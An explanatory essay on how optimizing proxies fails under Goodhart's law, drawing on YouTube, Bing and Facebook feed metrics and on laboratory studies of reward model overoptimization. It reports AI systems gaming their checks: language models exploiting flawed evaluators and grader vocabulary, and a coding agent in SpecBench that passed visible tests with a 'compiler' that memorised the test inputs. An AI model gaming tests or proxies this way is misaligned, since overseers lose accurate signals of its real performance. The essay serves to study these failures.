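# Deployed automated systems as evidence on how proxy optimization fails

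## Proxies, goals and what would count as evidence

Proxy optimization means improving a system by raising a measurable quantity (the proxy) that stands in for something harder to measure (the goal). Social media feeds, ad auctions, pricing software and chatbots work this way. Engineers cannot observe whether a viewer was glad to have seen a video, so they tune the system to increase clicks or minutes watched.

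Optimizing a proxy often works, but it can fail in a well-known way, described by Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits the more familiar wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither wording specifies how much pressure it takes, how fast the measure degrades, or whether the goal merely lags or actually gets worse. Companies have been optimizing proxies on very large numbers of people for two decades, so their records are an obvious place to look for answers.

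YouTube's early recommendations are a simple case. The company designed its search and suggestion features to drive views, which begin with a click. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, a 2012 notice to video makers, YouTube conceded that this had rewarded videos that attracted clicks over videos that people went on to watch. A later YouTube post about its recommendation system describes a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights. The thumbnail suggests match footage, but the video shows someone in a bedroom talking about the match, and the fan clicks through several of these before finding the highlights. The system counted each of those clicks as a success. When YouTube added watch time to its ranking in 2012, views immediately fell 20%, while total watch time rose.

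Clicks were the proxy here, and the goal was the viewer's satisfaction. YouTube and its advertisers have their own goals too, so anyone claiming a failure has to say whose goal was not met. YouTube then replaced clicks with watch time, which is also a proxy. It includes the hours of someone who stays up late on random videos and regrets it. YouTube later began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* quotes the director, Beaupré: "No metric on its own is a good indicator of value."

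### Three claims that need separate evidence

Optimization strength is how hard a system pushes on its proxy, for instance how many options it searches before choosing one. The gap is the improvement in the proxy minus the improvement in the goal, both measured from the same starting point. Overoptimization is the range in which a further rise in the proxy lowers the goal.

People who invoke Goodhart's law often conflate three claims. The first is that the gap between the proxy and the goal grows, which can happen while the goal keeps improving. The second is that the goal stops improving, so extra effort raises only the proxy score. The third and most serious is that the goal falls below where it started, in which case everyone who shares that goal would have been better off with no optimization. The invented figures below put a proxy and a goal on one scale to show how the claims differ.

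| Optimization strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Gap at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | |
| Goal, if only the gap grows | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| Goal, if it stalls | 0 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 22 |
| Goal, if it falls but stays above its start | 0 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 27 |
| Goal, if it ends below its start | 0 | 6 | 2 | −5 | 35 |

Only the bottom two rows show overoptimization. At strength 1, all four goals are at 6, so we could not tell a harmless system from a damaging one by testing only at that strength.

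*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a real case of a stalled goal. An automatic process rewrote the instructions of a language model whose job included identifying defects, and a second model graded the first model's reasoning. One rewrite raised the share of passing grades from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the grader scored highly, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

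*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formally defines reward hacking by comparison with a base policy, a policy being the rule by which a system picks its actions. The proxy must correlate with the goal under the base policy, which rules out measures that were never sensible. Reward hacking happens when optimizing such a proxy leaves the goal worse off than it was under the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as cars drive normally. Training that maximizes average speed breaks this correlation, and commutes end up longer than before.

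In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is safe in the strict sense that raising it can never lower the goal. They found that, across all possible policies and excluding proxies that only rescale the goal, a proxy is safe only if either it or the goal is constant. So for nearly every proxy anyone would use, some change in policy raises the proxy and lowers the goal. The theorem does not show whether a given optimizer will make such a change, so that has to be measured.

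Majka and El-Mhamdi sort the outcomes more finely. They model optimization as discarding every option whose proxy score lies below a threshold, then raising the threshold without limit:

- No Goodhart effect: the proxy stays informative among the surviving options, and the average goal climbs to its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation between proxy and goal fades to zero among the survivors, yet the average goal still climbs to its maximum.
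- Weak: the average goal stays under some ceiling short of its maximum.
- Strong: the average goal sinks to its minimum.

The benign case arises under ordinary assumptions. Suppose the proxy is the goal plus an independent error, both are normally distributed, and the goal has twice the variance of the error. Raising an already high proxy threshold by one point then raises the average goal value by about two-thirds of a point. As the threshold rises, both the goal value and the gap between proxy and goal grow without limit. The terms "weak" and "strong" come from El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), which uses "strong" slightly differently, to mean that among the top-scoring options, a higher score goes with a lower goal value. All of these definitions describe extreme scores, and a deployed system may operate far from those extremes.

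The gap is also flawed as a statistic because its size depends on the units. A click rate of 5% cannot meaningfully be subtracted from an average rating of 3.8 stars. Wahi adds that a proxy equal to the goal plus a constant always differs from the goal but does no harm, since it ranks every option correctly. Even the sign varies between papers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the "proxy gap" for a single output as the true value minus the proxy. Where proxy and goal share no scale, it is sounder to report the two curves side by side.

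### Four ways a proxy fails

The likely outcome depends on why the proxy fails. Scott Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguished four mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defined them more carefully.

Regressional failure comes from noise. If a score is the goal plus random error, choosing the highest score also means choosing a large error. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that the best of six designs Microsoft tried for a house-search box on its property site raised revenue by almost 10%. When a winner is picked this way, part of its lead is usually luck. This failure does limited damage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that when the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, selection raises both in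 proportion to their variances, so the goal keeps rising with the proxy. Garrabrant advises still choosing the highest score in this case, but expecting the true value to be lower than the score.

Extremal failure happens when optimization pushes the system outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were known to be correlated. Gao and colleagues, then at the AI company OpenAI, worked with reward models, which learn to predict human preferences and whose scores serve as the proxy for training a chatbot. If longer answers were usually better in the examples, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. In experiments with the set-up behind InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, the researchers saw very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

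Garrabrant illustrates the same thing mathematically. In this example, the proxy and the goal are positively correlated, and their joint distribution is cut off at a large circle. If we draw points from the distribution and keep the one with the highest proxy value, both quantities rise at first as the number of draws increases. With enough draws, the selected point lies at the edge of the circle, where the proxy is at its maximum and the goal is back at its average. This happens without measurement noise or cheating. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, concludes that weak optimization may give no sign of the problem before a sharp change occurs.

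Causal failure occurs when a change raises the proxy by some means other than advancing the goal. Kohavi and colleagues report a bug in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine Bing that gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and the ads looked relatively good next to the bad results. Kohavi and colleagues concluded that Bing should aim for more visits per user, since satisfied people come back, and fewer queries per visit, provided that users finish their task. A later textbook chapter on such experiments, *Introduction and Motivation*, notes that Bing weighs revenue against measures of this sort, because revenue alone could justify filling a site with ads.

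Adversarial failure requires other people with their own aims. YouTube's 2012 notice mentions suggestive thumbnails made to draw clicks, creators who shortened their videos to improve retention, and others who stretched them to collect watch time. The social scientist Donald Campbell had long before described the general pattern that the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it.

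The mechanisms often occur together, and a single figure from a company is seldom enough to identify which one was at work. But they have different implications for stronger optimization. Regressional failure is smooth and fairly predictable when the variables are normally distributed. A creator who learns to game a ranking, or a boundary that nobody has reached yet, can change how the proxy relates to the goal without warning.

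### Measuring how hard a system optimizes

Laboratory work on language models mostly measures optimization strength by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and the policy it started from. This is the average, over the outputs the optimized policy produces, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. It is measured in nats and is zero if optimization changes nothing. If the new policy redraws from the old one until an output lands in a favoured set that had a one-in-ten chance under the old policy, every output it gives is ten times as likely as before, and the divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats.

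Best-of-n is the easiest method to analyse: draw n outputs, score them all and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Give each possible output a rank u between 0 and 1 according to its score, so that a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere in that interval. The best of n draws ranks below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density at u is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹, against 1 for a single draw. The average logarithm of that ratio is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and for the winning draw log u averages −1/n. This gives

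KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 1.40 nats for n = 10, 5.91 for n = 1,000 and 10.00 for n = 60,000. The sixtyfold increase in draws from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000 adds only about four nats. In an explainer on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error against the score, typically reached around 10 nats in tasks such as summarization before the true objective began to fall.

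Researchers long treated the formula for best-of-n divergence as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. If there are two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad, the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69 nats), while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws, which can be true of long free-text answers but not of yes-or-no answers.

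KL is also a poor measure for comparing optimization across methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization or overoptimization. A policy can drift a long way in directions unrelated to the score, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour. Nats are therefore useful as a scale within one method, but the same number of nats can reflect different amounts of optimization in different methods. This rarely matters for deployed systems, where the usable measures of strength are cruder: the number of candidates a feed scores for each slot, the weight it puts on predicted clicks, and the number of ads per hour.

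### What a case must supply

An anecdote like the Bing bug shows that a proxy can fail, but a case needs five things to show how failure scales with optimization strength.

1. A known proxy. Outsiders often have to guess what a system raises. YouTube describes a ranking that draws on 80 billion signals and follows no set formula.
2. A separate measure of the goal, which the system does not itself optimize. YouTube trains a model to predict survey answers and holds back some real answers to check the predictions, which is the right idea. The check is still a stand-in: introducing a post by Craswell and Radlinski, in *Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing*, Microsoft's Harry Shum wrote that no perfect measure of user satisfaction exists.
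3. A measure of optimization strength, in nats or in something plainer such as the number of options searched.
4. Several levels of that strength. Comparing "on" with "off" gives two points, and two points cannot reveal a peak. Medical researchers call measurements at many levels dose-response evidence.
5. A causal design, ideally one that assigns users to the different levels at random, as companies do in A/B tests. Otherwise the heavily optimized cases may differ from the rest for some unrelated reason.

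These five criteria apply to every deployed system in the following sections. The Bing bug has a known proxy and a randomized experiment behind it, but "very poor results" describes the harm to users without measuring it, and the bug was either present or absent, with no degrees in between. YouTube's switch to watch time is weaker evidence. The proxy is known, but the 20% drop in views measures the old proxy, the rise in watch time measures the new one, and neither company post gives figures for satisfaction before and after the switch. Wahi's case has a measure separate from the proxy, the precision on defects, but only for a single step.

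Laboratory experiments can supply all five, but with a trade-off. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and fitted curves to the large model's score as optimization against the small ones increased. The goal in that experiment is itself a model's output, so the experiment doesn't measure any difference between the large model and what people want.

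## How the gap grows in theory and in laboratory tests

When a proxy is wrong only because of random error, a few lines of algebra give the whole curve. Let X be the goal value of an option and Z an independent error, both normal with mean zero, so that the proxy score is X + Z. The average goal value among options with score c is then a straight line in c. Its slope is the covariance of X with the score, divided by the variance of the score. Because X and Z are independent, the covariance equals Var(X) and the variances add:

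E[X | X + Z = c] = c · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The rest of the score, c · Var(Z) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)), is the gap. If error makes up half the variance, each extra point on the proxy adds half a point of real improvement and half a point to the gap, however high the score already is.

The gap grows slowly under best-of-n. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 averages 3.24. If half the proxy's variance is error, the goal gains half of each amount, 0.77 and 1.62 proxy standard deviations, and the gap is equally large. A hundredfold increase in search therefore roughly doubles both the benefit and the gap. For large n, the average maximum approaches √(2 log n) standard deviations. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n, the goal and the gap both grow roughly with the square root of the divergence.

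The result still holds under some departures from normality. Gao and colleagues proved that the slope is approximately the same when the goal is normal and the error stays within a narrow range. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) deals more broadly with light-tailed error. Error is light-tailed, roughly, if the chance of an error larger than t shrinks at least exponentially as t grows. The paper proves that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal is light-tailed with no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty that keeps a policy near its starting point lets the goal rise without limit. Independent, light-tailed error therefore cannot explain a case in which the goal went down.

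### What makes the goal stall or fall

Heavy-tailed error gives a different curve. A heavy-tailed quantity, such as a financial return, takes extreme values more often than any exponential decay would allow. If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal is not, a very high proxy score usually comes from one enormous error and a typical goal value. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the average goal value of the surviving options eventually returns to the average for all options as the proxy threshold rises without limit. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the average goal value does not end below its starting point.

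Limiting the KL divergence from the starting policy does not prevent the gap from growing. Suppose the chance that the error in the score exceeds t is 1/t³ for every t above 1, so that errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces such errors 1% of the time, but is otherwise unchanged, raises its average score by about 15 with a divergence of only 0.15 nats. Producing errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs gives the same increase with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. Nearly all outputs stay the same, so the average goal value hardly changes.

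Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 chatbot outputs with the larger one. Most of the distributions looked close to normal, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also ran an adversarial search for sequences with very high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for that much divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, but it is reasonable evidence that these two models are light-tailed. It is not evidence about clicks, revenue or watch time, whose tails someone would have to measure separately.

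Even light-tailed error can stop the goal from improving if the error depends on the goal. In an example from the same paper, the goal has a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for options within one standard deviation of average quality, and is zero for all others. This proxy is unbiased, since the error averages zero at every level of quality. But nearly all of the very highest scores belong to mediocre options, because only those options have errors that can raise their scores. Kwa and colleagues think researchers see overoptimization with reward models that appear light-tailed because the error depends somewhat on the goal.

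A proxy may also contain no errors but leave something out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a world with several attributes that a person values and limited resources to spread among them. The proxy counts only some of these attributes. Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. The table follows this example from an illustrative starting point with high diversity and well-being, assuming no attribute can fall below zero.

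| | Start | | Peak | | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and engagement quality, each | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 7.07 |
| Diversity and well-being, each | 7 | 6.4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Proxy | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Total value | 16 | 18.8 | 20 | 16 | 14.1 |

The early trades raise total value because diversity and well-being are plentiful and revenue is scarce. Total value peaks when all four attributes are equal, then falls back to its starting level by the time the proxy reaches 14. The last 1% of improvement in the proxy takes total value below that level.

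In the general version of the model, the loss can be unlimited. The main condition is that a world pushed far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall very low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that under these conditions, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually drives total value below any given level, whatever the algorithm. In simple cases, diminishing returns to each attribute, relative to the resources it requires, are enough to satisfy the main condition.

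The theorem gives no rate, so it cannot be used to determine whether a real recommender is near the peak or far from it. It also assumes that the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that designers can achieve steady improvement if they keep switching the proxy to the attributes that currently matter most, provided that the optimizer wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the revisions. Companies revise their metrics, as YouTube did when it replaced clicks with watch time. Such revisions may keep a deployed system on the rising part of the curve, an effect that is absent from experiments with a fixed proxy.

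Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explained the turning point geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a walker wants to go north but follows a compass needle that points north-east. In an open field, every step takes the walker further north. Then the walker reaches a fence that runs slightly south of east. Walking along it still makes progress towards the north-east, but each step now leads further south.

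In reinforcement learning, each possible policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Together these points form a solid with flat faces. Any reward function of the usual kind is linear on this solid, so it corresponds to a direction, and the angle between two directions measures how much the two rewards disagree. If the angle between proxy and goal is below 90 degrees and training starts inside the solid, following the proxy at first improves performance on the goal. When training reaches a face, it has to continue along the surface, which may lead away from the goal. Stronger optimization reaches more faces, so there are more points at which performance on the goal can start to fall.

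To find out how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments of up to 512 states. They made proxies by blending the true reward with an unrelated one in varying proportions, and trained on each proxy at 27 levels of optimization pressure, which produced 30,400 data points in all. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the pressure increased. The decline was common, but most experiments didn't show it. The percentage depends on how the researchers generated the environments and blended the rewards, so we shouldn't take it as the failure rate of proxies in general.

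The geometry also suggests a rule for when to stop training. Given an upper limit on the angle between proxy and goal, training can stop as soon as performance on any goal within that angle might begin to fall. This rule prevented the decline in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The rule is deliberately cautious and stops training while performance on most goals within the angle would still be improving.

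### Measured curves for language models

The best-known measurements come from 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, which most later work builds on. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

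Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gold score, with the starting policy's score set to zero, they fitted two formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes how strongly the curve bends. Gao and colleagues relate α to regressional failure, because the proxy score rises roughly linearly with d and the difference between its slope and α reflects selection for noise. They attribute β mainly to extremal failure. The curve bends less for larger reward models, and the coefficients mostly change smoothly with model size.

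The formulas also give the point where overoptimization becomes outright harmful. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and so four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the score returns to its starting level at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence. Quadrupling the divergence in best-of-n takes far more samples. If the score peaked at n = 100, the formula would put the return to the starting level at roughly n = 5 million. A system that picks the best of a few thousand candidates could easily lose some of its gains to overoptimization, but it would be unlikely to lose all of them.

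For best-of-n, the researchers predicted the gold scores in advance. They chose the formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The extrapolated curve matched the gold scores well. They had no comparable test for reinforcement learning, and the reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. They also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which was close to linear in d but not close enough to extrapolate. Because the gap is the difference between the two scores, their laws predict the gold score better than the gap.

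The smooth curves are also averages over many questions, and they do not appear in the scores for a single question. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer the proxy scored highest at n = 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 the top answer was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34, and at n = 30,000 it was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

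The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy faster. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started from a higher score. Two sizes are thin evidence for a general rule. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and gave no better score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

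They also used the formula to estimate how much fresh feedback would help. If developers retrain the reward model k times during optimization, the final score should rise by β · d · log k, assuming the coefficients stay the same each time and the distances can be added together. Retraining would reduce the bend in the curve but would not recover anything lost to noise. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the laws may not hold for models that can.

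*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways the goal can change as n increases in best-of-n: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper's theorem allows at most one turning point for any bounded goal, which would make the best n easy to find, but it needs the further condition that the average goal value, plotted against proxy rank, turns at most once. Suppose a proxy places good answers in the top 10–15% of its ranking, worthless ones almost everywhere else, and good ones again in the top 0.01%. Increasing n first raises the goal, then lowers it as worthless answers ranked above the 10–15% band are selected, and finally raises it again. A single turning point is a reasonable expectation for a smooth proxy, but a measured decline does not guarantee that the goal will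 keep falling.

The hump also appears in training methods that have no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization, which uses the policy's own probabilities instead. The theory of KL-penalized training implies a fixed relation between an answer's reward and how much more likely the ideal policy is to give that answer than the starting policy is. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without an explicit score to maximize.

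Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three methods of this kind on summaries of Reddit posts. They used models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, seven strengths of the KL constraint, and GPT-4 as the judge. Loosening the constraint at first raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the reference summaries, then lowered it. Under loose constraints, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula, so the results give no reason to prefer either of the two known shapes.

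In these experiments the smallest model overoptimized most. This does not contradict the finding that policy size made no difference, because in direct methods the policy also serves as the reward model. A small policy is therefore a small reward model too, and Gao and colleagues had found that small reward models give worse results. Rafailov and colleagues also found that smaller models relied more on a simple feature, answer length. Correcting for length did not remove the decline.

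### A ceiling set by the preference data

More training data makes a reward model harder to exploit, but Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for how much harder. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. The best achievable gain grows as the square root of either the permitted KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the training data, whichever is smaller.

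Their model is deliberately simple, and close to one in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). Every possible response has a goal value drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A share p of the responses is relevant to any given prompt. The developer sees M comparisons between pairs of responses and must then choose a response without moving more than K nats from a starting policy that knows nothing about the values. The gain over that policy cannot exceed

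σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the KL limit, it uses a standard inequality that relates a quantity's average under one distribution to its behaviour under another. This inequality caps the gain at K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The cap is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The data limit arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. Only about 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt. Even someone who knew their exact values could do no better than pick the best of 2pM normal draws, so the √(2 log n) formula from the noise-only case applies again, with n = 2pM. Both limits apply at once, so the gain cannot exceed the smaller one.

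A developer can come close to this ceiling by comparing every pair among √(2M) responses, which takes at most M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. The square root inside the logarithm lowers the gain by a factor of only about √2. Mistakes in the comparisons change the constant but not the form of the law.

The KL budget should therefore grow roughly with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, while a larger one allows changes that the data cannot guide. The law gives an upper bound on the gain and does not imply the decline that experiments show beyond the best budget. It does imply that adding data helps only a little. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

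Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off, for a total of 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, they recorded the gold score at the best n.

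A straight line in √log M explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation across ten settings, covering different proxy sizes, noisy and noise-free labels, and two ways of optimizing. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels and best-of-n, it explained 99.2%, compared with 99.0% for a line in log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M fit slightly better than √log M when the same proxy learned from noisy labels, but √log M had a clearer advantage for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels. The experiments therefore show that returns to data diminish very quickly, but give weaker evidence for the square root.

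The fits also test only half of the law. Because each point uses the best n for its proxy, they show how the peak depends on M, but not whether the gain follows the smaller of log M and K. Larger datasets in the main experiment always contained more prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so some of the benefit may come from the variety of prompts. The gold scores were also not quite normally distributed. For the four prompts whose distributions were examined, the low scores extended further than the high ones. The law still fitted, which suggests it does not depend closely on the assumption of normality.

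### More capable optimizers

A system can optimize a proxy harder by drawing more samples or by using a more capable optimizer. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made the first systematic study of how capability affects the outcome. They trained agents on nine deliberately flawed proxies in four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, managing blood sugar and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They measured capability mainly by the number of parameters, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some tasks they also varied training time, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations.

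Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents earned less true reward under five of the nine proxies, and under four of those five the drop came suddenly once the agents passed a certain size. In one case a car had to merge onto a highway. As in the traffic simulation of Laidlaw and colleagues, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. Small models merged, slowing the traffic a little. Larger models stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the many cars on the highway moving quickly but left the stopped car's passengers stuck. The small models' results showed no sign of this change, so Pan and colleagues warned against judging safety by extrapolating a trend.

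The count of five depends on whose goal one adopts. In the blood-sugar task, larger models reduced the proxy, the patient's medical risk. They scored worse because the study's goal was that of a patient short of money, for whom the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. In the pandemic task, larger models kept hospital use and average restrictions low by acting early, but they lost true reward because the goal also included political cost. These are real conflicts between objectives, but a patient who cared only about health would have preferred the larger models.

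Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and goal early in training and again at the highest proxy score. It was usually positive, even where the true reward fell, so a decent correlation does not guarantee that the true reward will rise with the proxy. But merging, the most striking failure, was the only case in which the correlation was negative.

Later studies of language models report conflicting effects of model size. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (June 2026) supports the idea of a threshold, reporting that models began to exploit a flawed evaluator only at a size where they could also predict what it would accept. The rate of exploitation rose from 0.48 at 7 billion parameters to 0.65 at 14 billion. By contrast, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports less hacking in larger models, although the rate was still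 11.9% at 32 billion parameters under the best combination of reward and data.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) also found smaller gaps in stronger models. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification and a set of visible tests. The visible tests check features one at a time, while hidden tests check the same features in combination. A database, for instance, must pass separate visible tests for joining tables and for grouping rows, and hidden tests with queries that do both. The gap is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate, so proxy and goal are measured here on the same scale. Almost every model scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but none had a gap of zero.

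The results probably disagree because the agents had different guidance. In the simulations of Pan and colleagues, the agent had only the proxy to guide it, so extra ability could only go into raising the proxy. A coding agent can also read the specification, and a stronger model is better at implementing it. The *SpecBench* gap also includes failures that involve no exploitation, since a weak model may pass the simple tests and fail the combined ones. Some agents clearly did exploit the tests, including one that produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that only memorized the test inputs.

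Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap as agents kept revising their programs, and found that the typical gap never disappeared and the worst gaps often widened. The gap also grew with the size of the task, rising at the 90th percentile by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. However, length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it is a poor predictor of the gap in any single project.

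## Engagement ranking in social media feeds

The company that runs a social media feed chooses the proxy and how strongly to optimize it, so outsiders cannot vary them as laboratory researchers do. The evidence comes instead from leaked company documents and from researchers who survey users about their feeds or change what they see.

### How a feed orders posts

Engagement ranking starts with a pool of candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the default feed on X adds posts from accounts the user does not follow. A model then predicts how likely this user is to take each of several actions on each post. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that Twitter, which became X in July 2023, predicted ten actions that April. They included retweeting, replying, watching an embedded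 video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and shows the posts in order of their totals:

score = w₁ · P(action 1) + w₂ · P(action 2) + …

Company employees choose the weights, and their choice can matter as much as the predictions. The table below applies three weights Facebook adopted in 2018 to two posts with invented probabilities.

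| | Weight | Photo of a friend's dog | Article about a political row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Comment | 30 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Score | | 0.60 | 1.14 |

With equal weights, the photo would outscore the article, 0.23 to 0.11. If a reaction stays at five points, the article moves ahead once a comment is worth more than three likes. This happens even if the predictions are perfectly accurate. The error, if there is one, is treating a comment on the article as the same kind of event as a comment on the photo.

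The weights determine which proxy the feed optimizes. How strongly it optimizes that proxy depends on other settings, such as the number of candidates. A feed that fills ten places from 1,000 candidates keeps the top 1%, while one that fills ten places from 20 keeps the top half. Relative to random selection from the same pool, the KL divergence is 4.6 nats in the first case and 0.7 in the second.

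### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best-documented choice of weights is the one Facebook made for its News Feed in 2018. Much of the record comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed to US authorities in 2021.

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook declined through 2017. In January 2018 the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing, which research had linked to poorer well-being. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports a second motive found in internal documents, which was that staff feared people who interacted less would eventually leave. The new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), was therefore a proxy for both users'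 well-being and the company's need to keep them active.

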